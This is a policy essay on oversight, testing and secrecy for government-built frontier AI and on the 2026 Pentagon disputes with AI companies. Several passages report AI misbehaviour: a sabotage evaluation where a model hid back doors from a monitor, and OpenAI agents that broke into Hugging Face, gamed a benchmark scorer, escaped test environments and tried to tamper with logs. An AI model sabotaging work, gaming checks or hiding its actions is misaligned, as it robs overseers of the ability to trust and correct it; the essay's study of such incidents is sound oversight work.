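Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, makes the best case for testing inside the national security agencies in his essay alongside Horowitz's. He argues that because the government depends on models it did not design and cannot replicate, it needs its own way to decide when to trust them, and bargaining power over the companies that make them. Under his "assured intelligence" approach, agencies make assurance a condition of the contract. They test a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, and can disconnect it as soon as it goes wrong. Commanders and agency heads answer for the result because they already have the authority to act on it.

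This argument is persuasive for a government that buys AI. The buyer's testers have good reason to doubt the vendor, since their side will suffer if the product fails. They can also insist on tests that a company would not think of.

The argument weakens once the government builds the model. Agency testers would be judging their own government's work, after their superiors had spent billions on it and perhaps promised it to the president. They would need another reason to have the skepticism that makes a buyer a good tester. Nguyen himself does not want the executive branch to carry the burden alone. In the Council on Foreign Relations' assessment, he and Horowitz both want Congress involved, and Nguyen asks it to write the assurance mechanisms into law and fund independent evaluation.

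The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the executive order on similar grounds. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no qualified outsider can catch errors. The group proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centers run by the nonprofit MITRE, assess the models. These centers have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and take no money from the AI companies whose models they would assess.

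That would be a real improvement for commercial models. It would help less for a model the Pentagon built, because the Pentagon sponsors several of these centers and they depend on its contracts. A center with a different sponsor would be better. The Energy Department's laboratories could examine Pentagon models, for example, and Pentagon-funded centers could examine the Energy Department's. Both departments answer to the same president, but they have separate budgets and their staff have separate careers, which should make it easier for testers to report bad results.

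AI companies are poorly placed to object, since they also choose and pay many of their evaluators. But the administration has asked more of them than of itself. Under the White House Accord, companies should have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all of it. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor and 31 January 2027 for the board committees to meet. NSPM-11 does not require an auditor from outside the agency that builds a model.

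If a US state laboratory trained a frontier model by the end of 2030, there is around an 80 percent chance that it would run formal tests for dangerous capabilities before wide use. Its staff would know the commercial methods, and many would have worked at the companies that invented them. The chance that an evaluator from outside the department that built the model would get enough access to challenge the results is perhaps one in three. The chance that testers without clearances would examine the model before its first operational use is below 10 percent. All three figures would be higher for a state-directed consortium, because the companies would bring their evaluation teams and would probably want to test the model before running it on their own computers.

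## Who would learn what the tests and incidents showed?

If a government laboratory found that its model could deceive the people monitoring it, the news would go up the chain of command and perhaps to a few members of Congress, but almost nobody else would hear of it. Most of what a national-security program learned about its own model would be classified, meaning that only people with a clearance and a need to know could legally see it. AI companies keep secrets too, but their readers, critics and former employees have many more ways to find out about a bad result.

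### How classification works

The basic American rules for classifying information come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Only officials with "original classification authority" can classify new information. They are the president, the vice president, some agency heads, and people to whom they have delegated the power in writing. The official must be able to describe the harm disclosure would do. Information is Confidential if its release would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

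Everyone else applies those decisions. An engineer who writes a report on a secret model looks up the program's classification guide and copies the right marking onto each page. Most documents become classified this way, so a few early decisions about what is sensitive can determine who reads years of test reports.

A person with a clearance can read a classified file only if whoever holds it decides that they need it for official work. Special access programs are stricter and admit only a list of named people. The heads of a few departments, including Defense and Energy, can create such a program when they think the ordinary rules give too little protection, and sometimes even the program's existence is secret. The Air Force flew the F-117 stealth fighter for seven years before acknowledging it in 1988. A model that the military thought could decide the outcome of a war would be an obvious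 candidate for a special access program.

The order does bar officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or error or to avoid embarrassment, and from classifying basic research that has no clear connection to national security. A discovery that some training method makes models deceptive might count as basic research. But the order also lets officials classify information about weaknesses in national-security systems, and an agency could easily describe the same discovery that way. It probably would, because officials rarely harm their careers by classifying too much.

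The Pentagon itself thinks its classification system works badly. ExecutiveGov describes an October 2026 memo in which Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg complained that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications and trap important data. According to an earlier Air Force notice, hundreds of officials hold original classification authority, overclassification is frequent, and there is a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Feinberg wants to try AI tools to make classification decisions more consistent. The tools could reduce mistakes, but they would still follow classification guides written by people with good reasons to be cautious.

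The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but its first exemption lets agencies withhold properly classified material. A requester can sue, but judges rarely overrule an official who swears that release would do harm. An agency can also refuse to say whether the records exist, and probably would if asked about a secret AI project.

People harmed by a secret program face a similar obstacle in court. In 1948 an Air Force B-29 crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued and requested the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report, although no judge had read it. Decades later, a daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report, which described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment. An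 appeals court still refused to reopen the case. A company damaged by a military AI agent could lose its lawsuit because the government withheld the agent's records, even if those records showed simple negligence.

### One bad result in two kinds of laboratory

Anthropic tests whether its models can hide sabotage inside ordinary work, such as adding a back door to a computer system, while an automated monitor tries to catch it. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 percent of the time on one version of the test, in which the monitor could not see the model's reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5, a much weaker model, succeeded 6 percent of the time.

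The evaluators who ran the test would see such a result first, then their colleagues in alignment and security and the executives who decide on release. Staff who thought the executives were taking it too lightly could raise concerns through internal channels, which Anthropic says include an emergency alert system and a general forum. Some outsiders, such as METR's embedded employees, could learn of it before the public. Government testers from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have worked with unprotected versions of Claude and internal documents on its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

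After publication, customers, journalists, rival labs, regulators in Sacramento and Brussels, and foreign spies can all read the findings. A graduate student in another country can question how well the monitor worked and try a similar test on the model. Anthropic chooses what to publish and how to word it, but it does publish conclusions that reflect badly on its models. In August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk from models acting in unintended ways, from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity testing.

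Suppose a model in a Pentagon special access program gets the same 49 percent. The tester tells her team leader, who tells the program manager. The program's security officer checks the marking on the report. Cleared managers at the contractor and the senior official responsible for the program also see it. If they think it is important enough, it goes to the small group of officials who oversee special access programs under the deputy defense secretary, then to the secretary, the White House security staff and the president.

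A cyber unit could be cleared to run the model without being cleared to read about its development, and might receive a one-page summary saying that the model had met its requirements. Congress might not learn the test result either. The Pentagon sends the defense committees a yearly report on its special access programs, but it mainly covers costs, schedules and progress, so it could easily leave out a single test. For the most sensitive programs, the secretary of defense can waive the usual report and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

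One advantage of classified reporting is that several of the people who read the results can stop the program the same day, whereas most readers of a system card can only object. But the people with that power would have to recognize a result as alarming without being able to ask an expert outside the program.

### Findings that officials withhold without classifying them

Officials can also keep findings from the public without classifying them. In June 2026, White House officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies carried out the new executive order on testing. This comes from a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The officials had already made the center take down an announcement about its work with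 Google, Microsoft and xAI. The center continued testing, but its findings stayed inside the government.

The halt has continued even though much of the stated reason for it no longer applies. Officials completed the order's testing framework by 1 August, yet the center was still not publishing in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped. Two former officials told AP that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention, while critics worry that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry. AP gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders could not notice one without publication.

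The reluctance to publish predates this administration. In October 2024, about 40 researchers took part in a two-day exercise for NIST, CAISI's parent institute, and found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards of AI systems. NIST never released the results. WIRED's sources said officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee added that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too.

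Britain now tells the public more about some American models than the US government does. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute found, but none that CAISI found.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on choosing targets, which anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon did not publish it. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV revealed the changes, which a military spokesperson called "significant". The only edition available to the public dates from 2018. A request under the Freedom of Information Act could still get the new edition released, since requests brought out some earlier editions and the exemption for classified records would not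 apply. But a request can take years, and the Pentagon may claim another exemption.

Tucker (2026), *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the White House was also working with AI companies on secret safety measures by early August. Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy around the testing framework. It argues that the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, so the government has little to hide. It also argues that the framework's real use is to give officials an early look at new cyber capabilities, which they would want to keep private anyway. That is a fair reason to withhold a list of working attacks, but a weaker reason to withhold the general standard for deciding which models are dangerous.

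In most of these cases the government withheld what it knew about a model someone else had built, and OpenAI and Anthropic still published their own cards. If the government had built the model, there would be no separate developer to publish one.

### Do government-only models have system cards?

Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil are versions of Claude and ChatGPT made only for the state, and neither appears to have a public system card. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* gives no results from the models' safety tests and no figure for how much less often they refuse requests involving classified material. A system card would normally include such a figure, because a model that refuses fewer legitimate requests may also refuse fewer harmful ones.

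Secrecy can explain some of this silence. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quotes a person familiar with Claude Gov as saying at its launch that the models could work in top-secret environments. Secrecy explains less about ChatGPT Mil, which launched on 31 August 2026 for sensitive but unclassified work. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that models need security testing involving the NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency before they can join GenAI.mil. Neither agency seems to have published what it found. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), describes a custom product built to high standards.

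The companies may see no need for separate system cards for military models. If ChatGPT Mil is an ordinary OpenAI model on a separate server with some extra features, the ordinary model's card covers most of what matters. Outsiders cannot tell how far that is true. California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model, but the developer is the first to judge whether a modification is substantial. Anthropic publishes a full card even for Haiku 5.5, its small commercial model, so a lack of staff does not explain the absence of cards for military models.

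These variants are the closest existing evidence of how a government program would handle disclosure, but they come from companies that usually publish. A US government laboratory that trained a frontier model for national security would be even less likely to publish. There is around a 10 percent chance that it would release anything comparable to a system card within a year of first using the model. A laboratory with a civilian scientific mission would be much more likely to do so, since its researchers would expect to publish.

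### What the public learned about the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. OpenAI's staff were meanwhile investigating what the agents had done. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction based on an OpenAI conference talk, the staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that it already had, and realized that OpenAI was responsible for the attack.

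OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and later named CrowdStrike, a security company, among the advisers checking its findings. Hugging Face published its own technical report. Adrien Carreira, who helped write that report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been working out what it could do (Fortune, 2026). The agents were looking for answers that would help them pass a benchmark called ExploitGym.

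Two longer reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI's 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The agents had been running with reduced safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report also shows that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

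The other report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the results of six days' work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist. In a short summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

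OpenAI controlled much of what outsiders could learn about how its agents hacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, although the version on Wijk and colleagues' web page gives a start date of 26 June. OpenAI could also redact the report, though the investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR has since called for deeper investigations that would trace bad behavior to particular training runs and might take months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on a reposted copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that the law should force companies to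 accept investigators with the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash.

The public could have that argument because it knew the terms. Most of these channels would have been closed if the agents had belonged to a classified program.

| Channel | What happened in 2026 | In a classified program |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's account | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and published a technical report | Probably the same, but without knowing whose agents they were |
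| Contact between developer and victim | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials | Only if officials agreed to reveal the program or found a way to warn the company without explaining |
| The developer's account | OpenAI published notices, updates and a 37-page report | A classified report for superiors and perhaps some committees |
| Outside investigation | METR and Redwood published 91 pages | Cleared investigators at most, with publication up to the agency |
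| Personal comment | An investigator gave her own views online | Prosecution if the comment revealed classified facts |

Classification would not have stopped Hugging Face from describing the attack, because the company would never have agreed to keep the program secret. But its engineers would have found a skilled attack by an unknown group, and might well have blamed a foreign government. American officials who knew the truth would then have had to choose between revealing the program and leaving the mistake uncorrected.

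The personal comment in the table appeared in Planned Obsolescence, where the investigator called the incident "a major warning shot" and perhaps the last one. Readers could check that opinion against 128 pages of published evidence. In a classified program, she could say that she was worried but could not explain her reasons.

When an incident stays inside the laboratory, there is no outside victim to report it. OpenAI's missed warnings were of this kind, and the public knows about them because OpenAI admitted them. The NSA, by contrast, has never published an account of how it lost hacking tools that it was widely reported to have built. Hackers published them in 2017, and one of the tools soon helped to spread an attack that shut down parts of Britain's health service. If a classified US program's AI agents broke into a private company on the scale of July's attack, there is perhaps a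 70 percent chance that the public would learn of the break-in within a year. The chance that the government would admit responsibility in that time is closer to 20 percent.

### Congress, inspectors general and whistleblowers

Congressional oversight is the strongest substitute for publishing test results and incident reports. Federal law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities. They would oversee a model built by the NSA or CIA, while the armed services and appropriations committees would oversee most Pentagon programs. Members of Congress do not need security clearances. They control funding and can demand documents, hold closed hearings and end a program.

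Legislators who receive secret briefings often lack the help they need to understand them. In 2003, after a briefing on a secret NSA surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program without consulting his staff. A briefing on why a model behaves differently during tests would be at least as hard to understand without staff.

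A committee with time and staff can learn much more. The Senate Intelligence Committee spent more than five years investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation program, read millions of pages of records, and published a summary of about 500 pages in 2014. During the investigation, CIA employees improperly gained access to the committee's computer files. The investigation was thorough, but the program had ended years before the summary was published. A frontier AI model may be obsolete within months, so an investigation this slow could end long after the model had been replaced.

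Inspectors general work inside the agencies, have broad access to records, and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The defense secretary can block an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, but must tell Congress why. The larger weakness is that a president can remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Even so, the Pentagon inspector general's office published a report in December 2025 finding that Defense Secretary Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of military strikes over the messaging app Signal.

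The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has staff with security clearances. In 2018 it reported that Pentagon testers had found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the major weapon systems under development, and that some program officials had dismissed the results as unrealistic. The report did not name the weapons. A similar audit is probably the best model for telling the public about a classified AI program, because it would reveal a pattern of problems without showing an enemy how to exploit them. But it would come late, since the 2018 report covered tests going back to 2012.

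All these overseers depend on somebody telling them where to look. An intelligence employee with an "urgent concern" can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine past that deadline, and it reached Congress only after a public fight. The law forbids retaliation against employees who use these channels, but those who face it generally have to seek a remedy inside the executive branch instead of suing.

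Leaking classified information to the press is a crime, and defendants charged under the Espionage Act cannot argue that the public needed to know. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who leaked one report on Russian election hacking, received a sentence of more than five years. Leaks would still happen, and more often in a program with thousands of employees than in one with a hundred. But a researcher who was only fairly sure that a model was dangerous would hesitate to risk prison over it.

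AI company employees who speak out take smaller risks and can have quick effects. AP reports that Trump made a series of policy changes in 2026 after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned and warned publicly about AI development. The resignation may not have caused the changes, which also followed several alarming incidents. But an engineer who resigned from a special access program probably couldn't have had the same effect, because they couldn't have described the work.

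At least one member of Congress would probably learn of a major failure in a government AI program within a year. Checking the program's explanation for a bad test would be harder than learning that the test went badly, because overseers would need independent experts as well as access.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national-security lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes secret government activity harder to oversee. The two black boxes are the AI system, whose own users may be unable to explain its output, and the secrecy around national-security decisions. Overseers who gain access to a secret program still cannot see the system's reasoning. Deeks worries that this will make it harder to keep government action lawful and competent, and to make officials justify what they do.

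By her argument, the older substitutes may work less well for AI. An inspector general investigating a mistaken air strike can read the orders, interview the officers and work out who believed what. If a model recommended the target, the most important reason may not be in any document. For the most dangerous uses of AI, she has suggested borrowing from the rules for covert action, which require the president to approve an operation and notify Congress. That would make somebody responsible and create a record, but it would not explain why the model made its recommendation.

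Deeks mostly addresses how agencies use AI to make decisions, while Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led *AI 2027*, is concerned with how developers build it. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), he predicts that the first company to build AGI will hide it for months and bring in the White House, partly to stop others from shutting the project down. His argument therefore closely fits a state-directed consortium.

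A few dozen people would have to work out whether the new system could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. They would be in a hurry, they would want to believe that they had not taken huge risks, and each outside expert they consulted would be another possible leak. Kokotajlo expects that some failures in such a rush would lead the AI to hide the problem. Such a failure could be catastrophic once people had given the AI enough access. If the system turned out to be trustworthy, the same few people would control something that could help them seize power.

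He wants the public to know what the best internal systems can do, and developers to publish a safety case (a written argument, with evidence, for why a system is safe) and keep it up to date. He also suggests giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access, but he does not want developers to release the weights. He estimates that this access would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the system. He says he is not very confident in any of these policies.

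The argument depends on whether outsiders would notice what insiders miss. OpenAI's insiders missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack, and METR and Redwood learned a lot in six days. But METR and Redwood had raw records and desks at OpenAI. Ten thousand people with ordinary access to a model might each add much less, so Kokotajlo's upper figure looks too high, though even his lower figure would be a large improvement on a few dozen tired employees.

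### Theft, and the companies' own secrets

The best reason for secrecy is that advanced AI may be worth stealing. A hostile government or terrorist group that stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Detailed test results can also help attackers, which is why OpenAI did not name the browser that Astra broke into. Even announcing a new ability can show rivals that it is worth pursuing.

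Kokotajlo once found this reasoning persuasive. He now thinks that rivals will race as hard as they can anyway and that China's government will learn about an American AGI project whether or not the American public does. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from most of Congress but not from Stalin. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he says security experts at leading AI labs have told him that China has probably penetrated those labs already.

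That reply is weaker for a government program than for a company. A secure military laboratory might keep out spies who could get into a company's office in San Francisco, and some rivals, such as smaller countries and other American companies, lack spies as good as Stalin's. But an agency can protect its weights and training methods without hiding every result. It could announce that its model evaded a monitor half the time without helping anyone copy the model. The case for secrecy is strong for working cyberattacks and weapons knowledge, but weak for evidence that a model deceives its own operators.

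Companies also withhold much more than their system cards suggest. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic declined to name its largest public sources of training data, saying the information was proprietary. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that labs usually announced a new ability three to nine months after it first appeared internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model. Without the attack, the public might still know nothing about how that model behaved.

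Before release, a company's best model can be almost as hidden as a government's. But a company that wants to earn money from the model eventually has to offer it to customers, who can test it and share what they find. The company is also subject to state laws on incident reporting, and its employees can quit and talk. A government laboratory can use its model for years without showing it to anyone outside.

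## Who decides on deployment when the military is the customer or owner?

When the US military buys a frontier model, the company still decides whether to finish it and put it on the market, but officials decide most of what happens afterward. During 2026, the Pentagon and the White House used contracts, presidential policy and, in Anthropic's case, a blacklisting to take over choices that AI companies make themselves when they sell to other customers.

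OpenAI controls all five parts of the commercial deployment decision for Astra: the release threshold, the usage policy, the model's trained refusals and the filters around it, monitoring for misuse, and the power to change or withdraw the model. A civilian customer who dislikes any of these can only switch to a competitor.

An army has good reason to want more control over the AI it uses. It can't plan an operation around software that might refuse an order, change without warning or be withdrawn because its maker objects to the war. But taking that control means making decisions that people outside the military used to make.

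### Thirty days from release to fielding

In a strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with vendors for the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He made this a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that wants more time for a military version is at a disadvantage.

The rule leaves the first part of the deployment decision, the release threshold, largely to the company. If the military had applied it to Astra, the deadline would have been 3 October, a month after OpenAI began the public rollout on 3 September. The Pentagon would have had that month to find out whether the safeguards OpenAI judged sufficient for programmers, office workers and other customers were also sufficient for a headquarters in wartime.

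Hegseth also wanted to remove what he called blockers, including security approvals, testing and certification. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He could have meant the alignment of AI systems or agreement among Pentagon offices, but either reading favors fielding a model before everyone is satisfied with it.

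The incentives also favor fast deployment. The AI office ranks projects by speed and impact and reports on them every month, and additional money depends largely on measures of use and mission effect. A manager who holds a model back for further tests will score badly on speed, and no measure in the memorandum would reward the manager for preventing an accident. The only benchmark of model behavior that Hegseth ordered in the public text is for "objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning.

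Hegseth addressed usage policies more directly, requiring the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the vendor's own policy prohibits it. Defense One (2026) listed "responsible AI" among the blockers that the strategy would eliminate. This slightly overstates the text, in which Hegseth kept the term but redefined it as "hard-nosed realism".

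Hegseth wanted three million civilian and military personnel to have access to the leading models at every classification level. One of his seven priority projects would use AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks, and by early 2026 national security agencies relied on Claude for work such as intelligence analysis. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to PPC Land, Dario Amodei told CBS News that the company already supported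 98 to 99 percent of potential applications.

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove both limits. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). According to The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* (2026), he argued that AI surveillance posed new risks to basic liberties and that the safeguards fully autonomous weapons would need did not yet exist. Still, he offered to keep Claude available for as long as the military required and to help it move to another supplier.

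On the same day, more than 100 Google employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for similar limits on military use of Gemini, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2026).

On 27 February, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth issued a formal finding on 3 March under a 2018 supply-chain security law. He declared that Claude posed a significant risk, that no milder measure was reasonably available and that the matter was urgent. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Hegseth also designated the company under a second, narrower statute, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

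The early rulings split. A California court blocked a broader government ban on Claude, while the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let the Pentagon's own ban stand during the case. Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* reports that the D.C. Circuit judges saw the harm to Anthropic as mainly financial and the government's interest as wartime procurement. The military was using Claude in the war with Iran. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites CNBC reporting that Anthropic's models supported US operations there even after the talks had collapsed.

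On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic and set aside the designation under the narrower statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith does not fit that description. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by trying to make a public example of Anthropic.

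Anthropic lost in Washington on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The company's good intentions did not matter, because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also found that the contract dispute had caused the ban, not Anthropic's public advocacy of AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of the hostile acts listed beside it and warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

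This reasoning affects every AI company that sells to the Pentagon, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The ruling lets the defense secretary treat that training, one of the main commercial safeguards, as evidence of a threat to national security. To label a company a supply-chain risk, he must still find that such a threat exists and that there is no reasonable alternative. National Law Review suggests that even a software firm that can cut off a customer for not paying could now qualify as a supply-chain risk.

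On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their arguments that Hegseth announced his decision before finding reasons for it, and that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could get it blacklisted.

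A think tank aligned with Trump filed a brief backing the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant one because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a thin basis for a forecast, and full courts rehear very few appeals, so the odds look about even.

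The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms barred managing battles and developing weapons, a wider set of restrictions than the two Anthropic describes. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said not for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses.

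Anthropic could afford to keep its two limits. It says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market debut the day before Michael's interview. A company that depended on defense contracts would have had much more reason to drop the limits.

### What OpenAI and the others accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes several clauses, including additions from 2 March, and gives the company's account of what they achieve. That account differs from the quoted clauses in important places.

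| Subject | Contract language that OpenAI published | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| General use | "All lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols | Three red lines, backed by several layers of protection |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No use to direct autonomous weapons |
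| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of US persons, including with personal data bought from companies | No mass domestic surveillance |
| High-stakes decisions | The system will not take over decisions that existing authorities reserve for a person | No high-stakes automated decisions |
| NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies | None quoted | They may not use the service without a new agreement |
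| Hosting, filters and staff | None quoted | Cloud only; OpenAI runs the filters; its cleared staff take part |
| Ending the contract | None quoted | OpenAI can terminate if the government breaks the terms |

The weapons clause is much weaker than the red line it is supposed to protect. It forbids only what law or Pentagon policy already forbids, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows them after a senior review. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. The testing requirement cites the January 2023 version of the directive, but the sentence about human control refers to law and policy in general, without a date.

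OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because they run in the cloud and not on the weapon itself. That would rule out their use in a drone that has lost contact with its base, but a drone with a working data link could still get its targets from a model in a distant data center.

The surveillance clause is stronger because it covers data that the government could lawfully buy. But it applies only to intentional surveillance and leaves open what happens when an analyst comes across Americans' records while looking for something else. The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March that OpenAI had not released the contract, so outsiders could not check the promise about the NSA.

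Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post written from inside OpenAI, argues that critics paid too much attention to the wording of the agreement and that what counts is a shared understanding of how the Pentagon will use the models. A good working relationship prevents many disputes, but Anthropic had worked with the Pentagon longer than OpenAI, and its understanding with the Pentagon broke down within weeks of a new policy. Officials also change jobs, and their successors have only the text to go by.

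In July, OpenAI published general principles for national security work. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls them consistent with the three restrictions, and in November Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still reported a bar on directing autonomous weapons. The principles allow more than such a bar would. OpenAI opposes systems that choose and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization", but says this does not require a person to approve every action. People may instead decide in advance what type of target a system may attack, where and for how long, which is close to the Pentagon's own standard.

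The other suppliers are harder to compare. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon signed agreements in May with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks. It has since added xAI's Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform. The best guide to these suppliers' terms is what the Pentagon was demanding. According to Amodei, officials said in February that they would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", and Hegseth had already ordered that language into every AI contract. Google, Oracle and xAI therefore probably accepted some version of it, perhaps with qualifications like OpenAI's. While defending its own deal, OpenAI claimed that other labs had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, but it named no company.

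### Who can switch a model off

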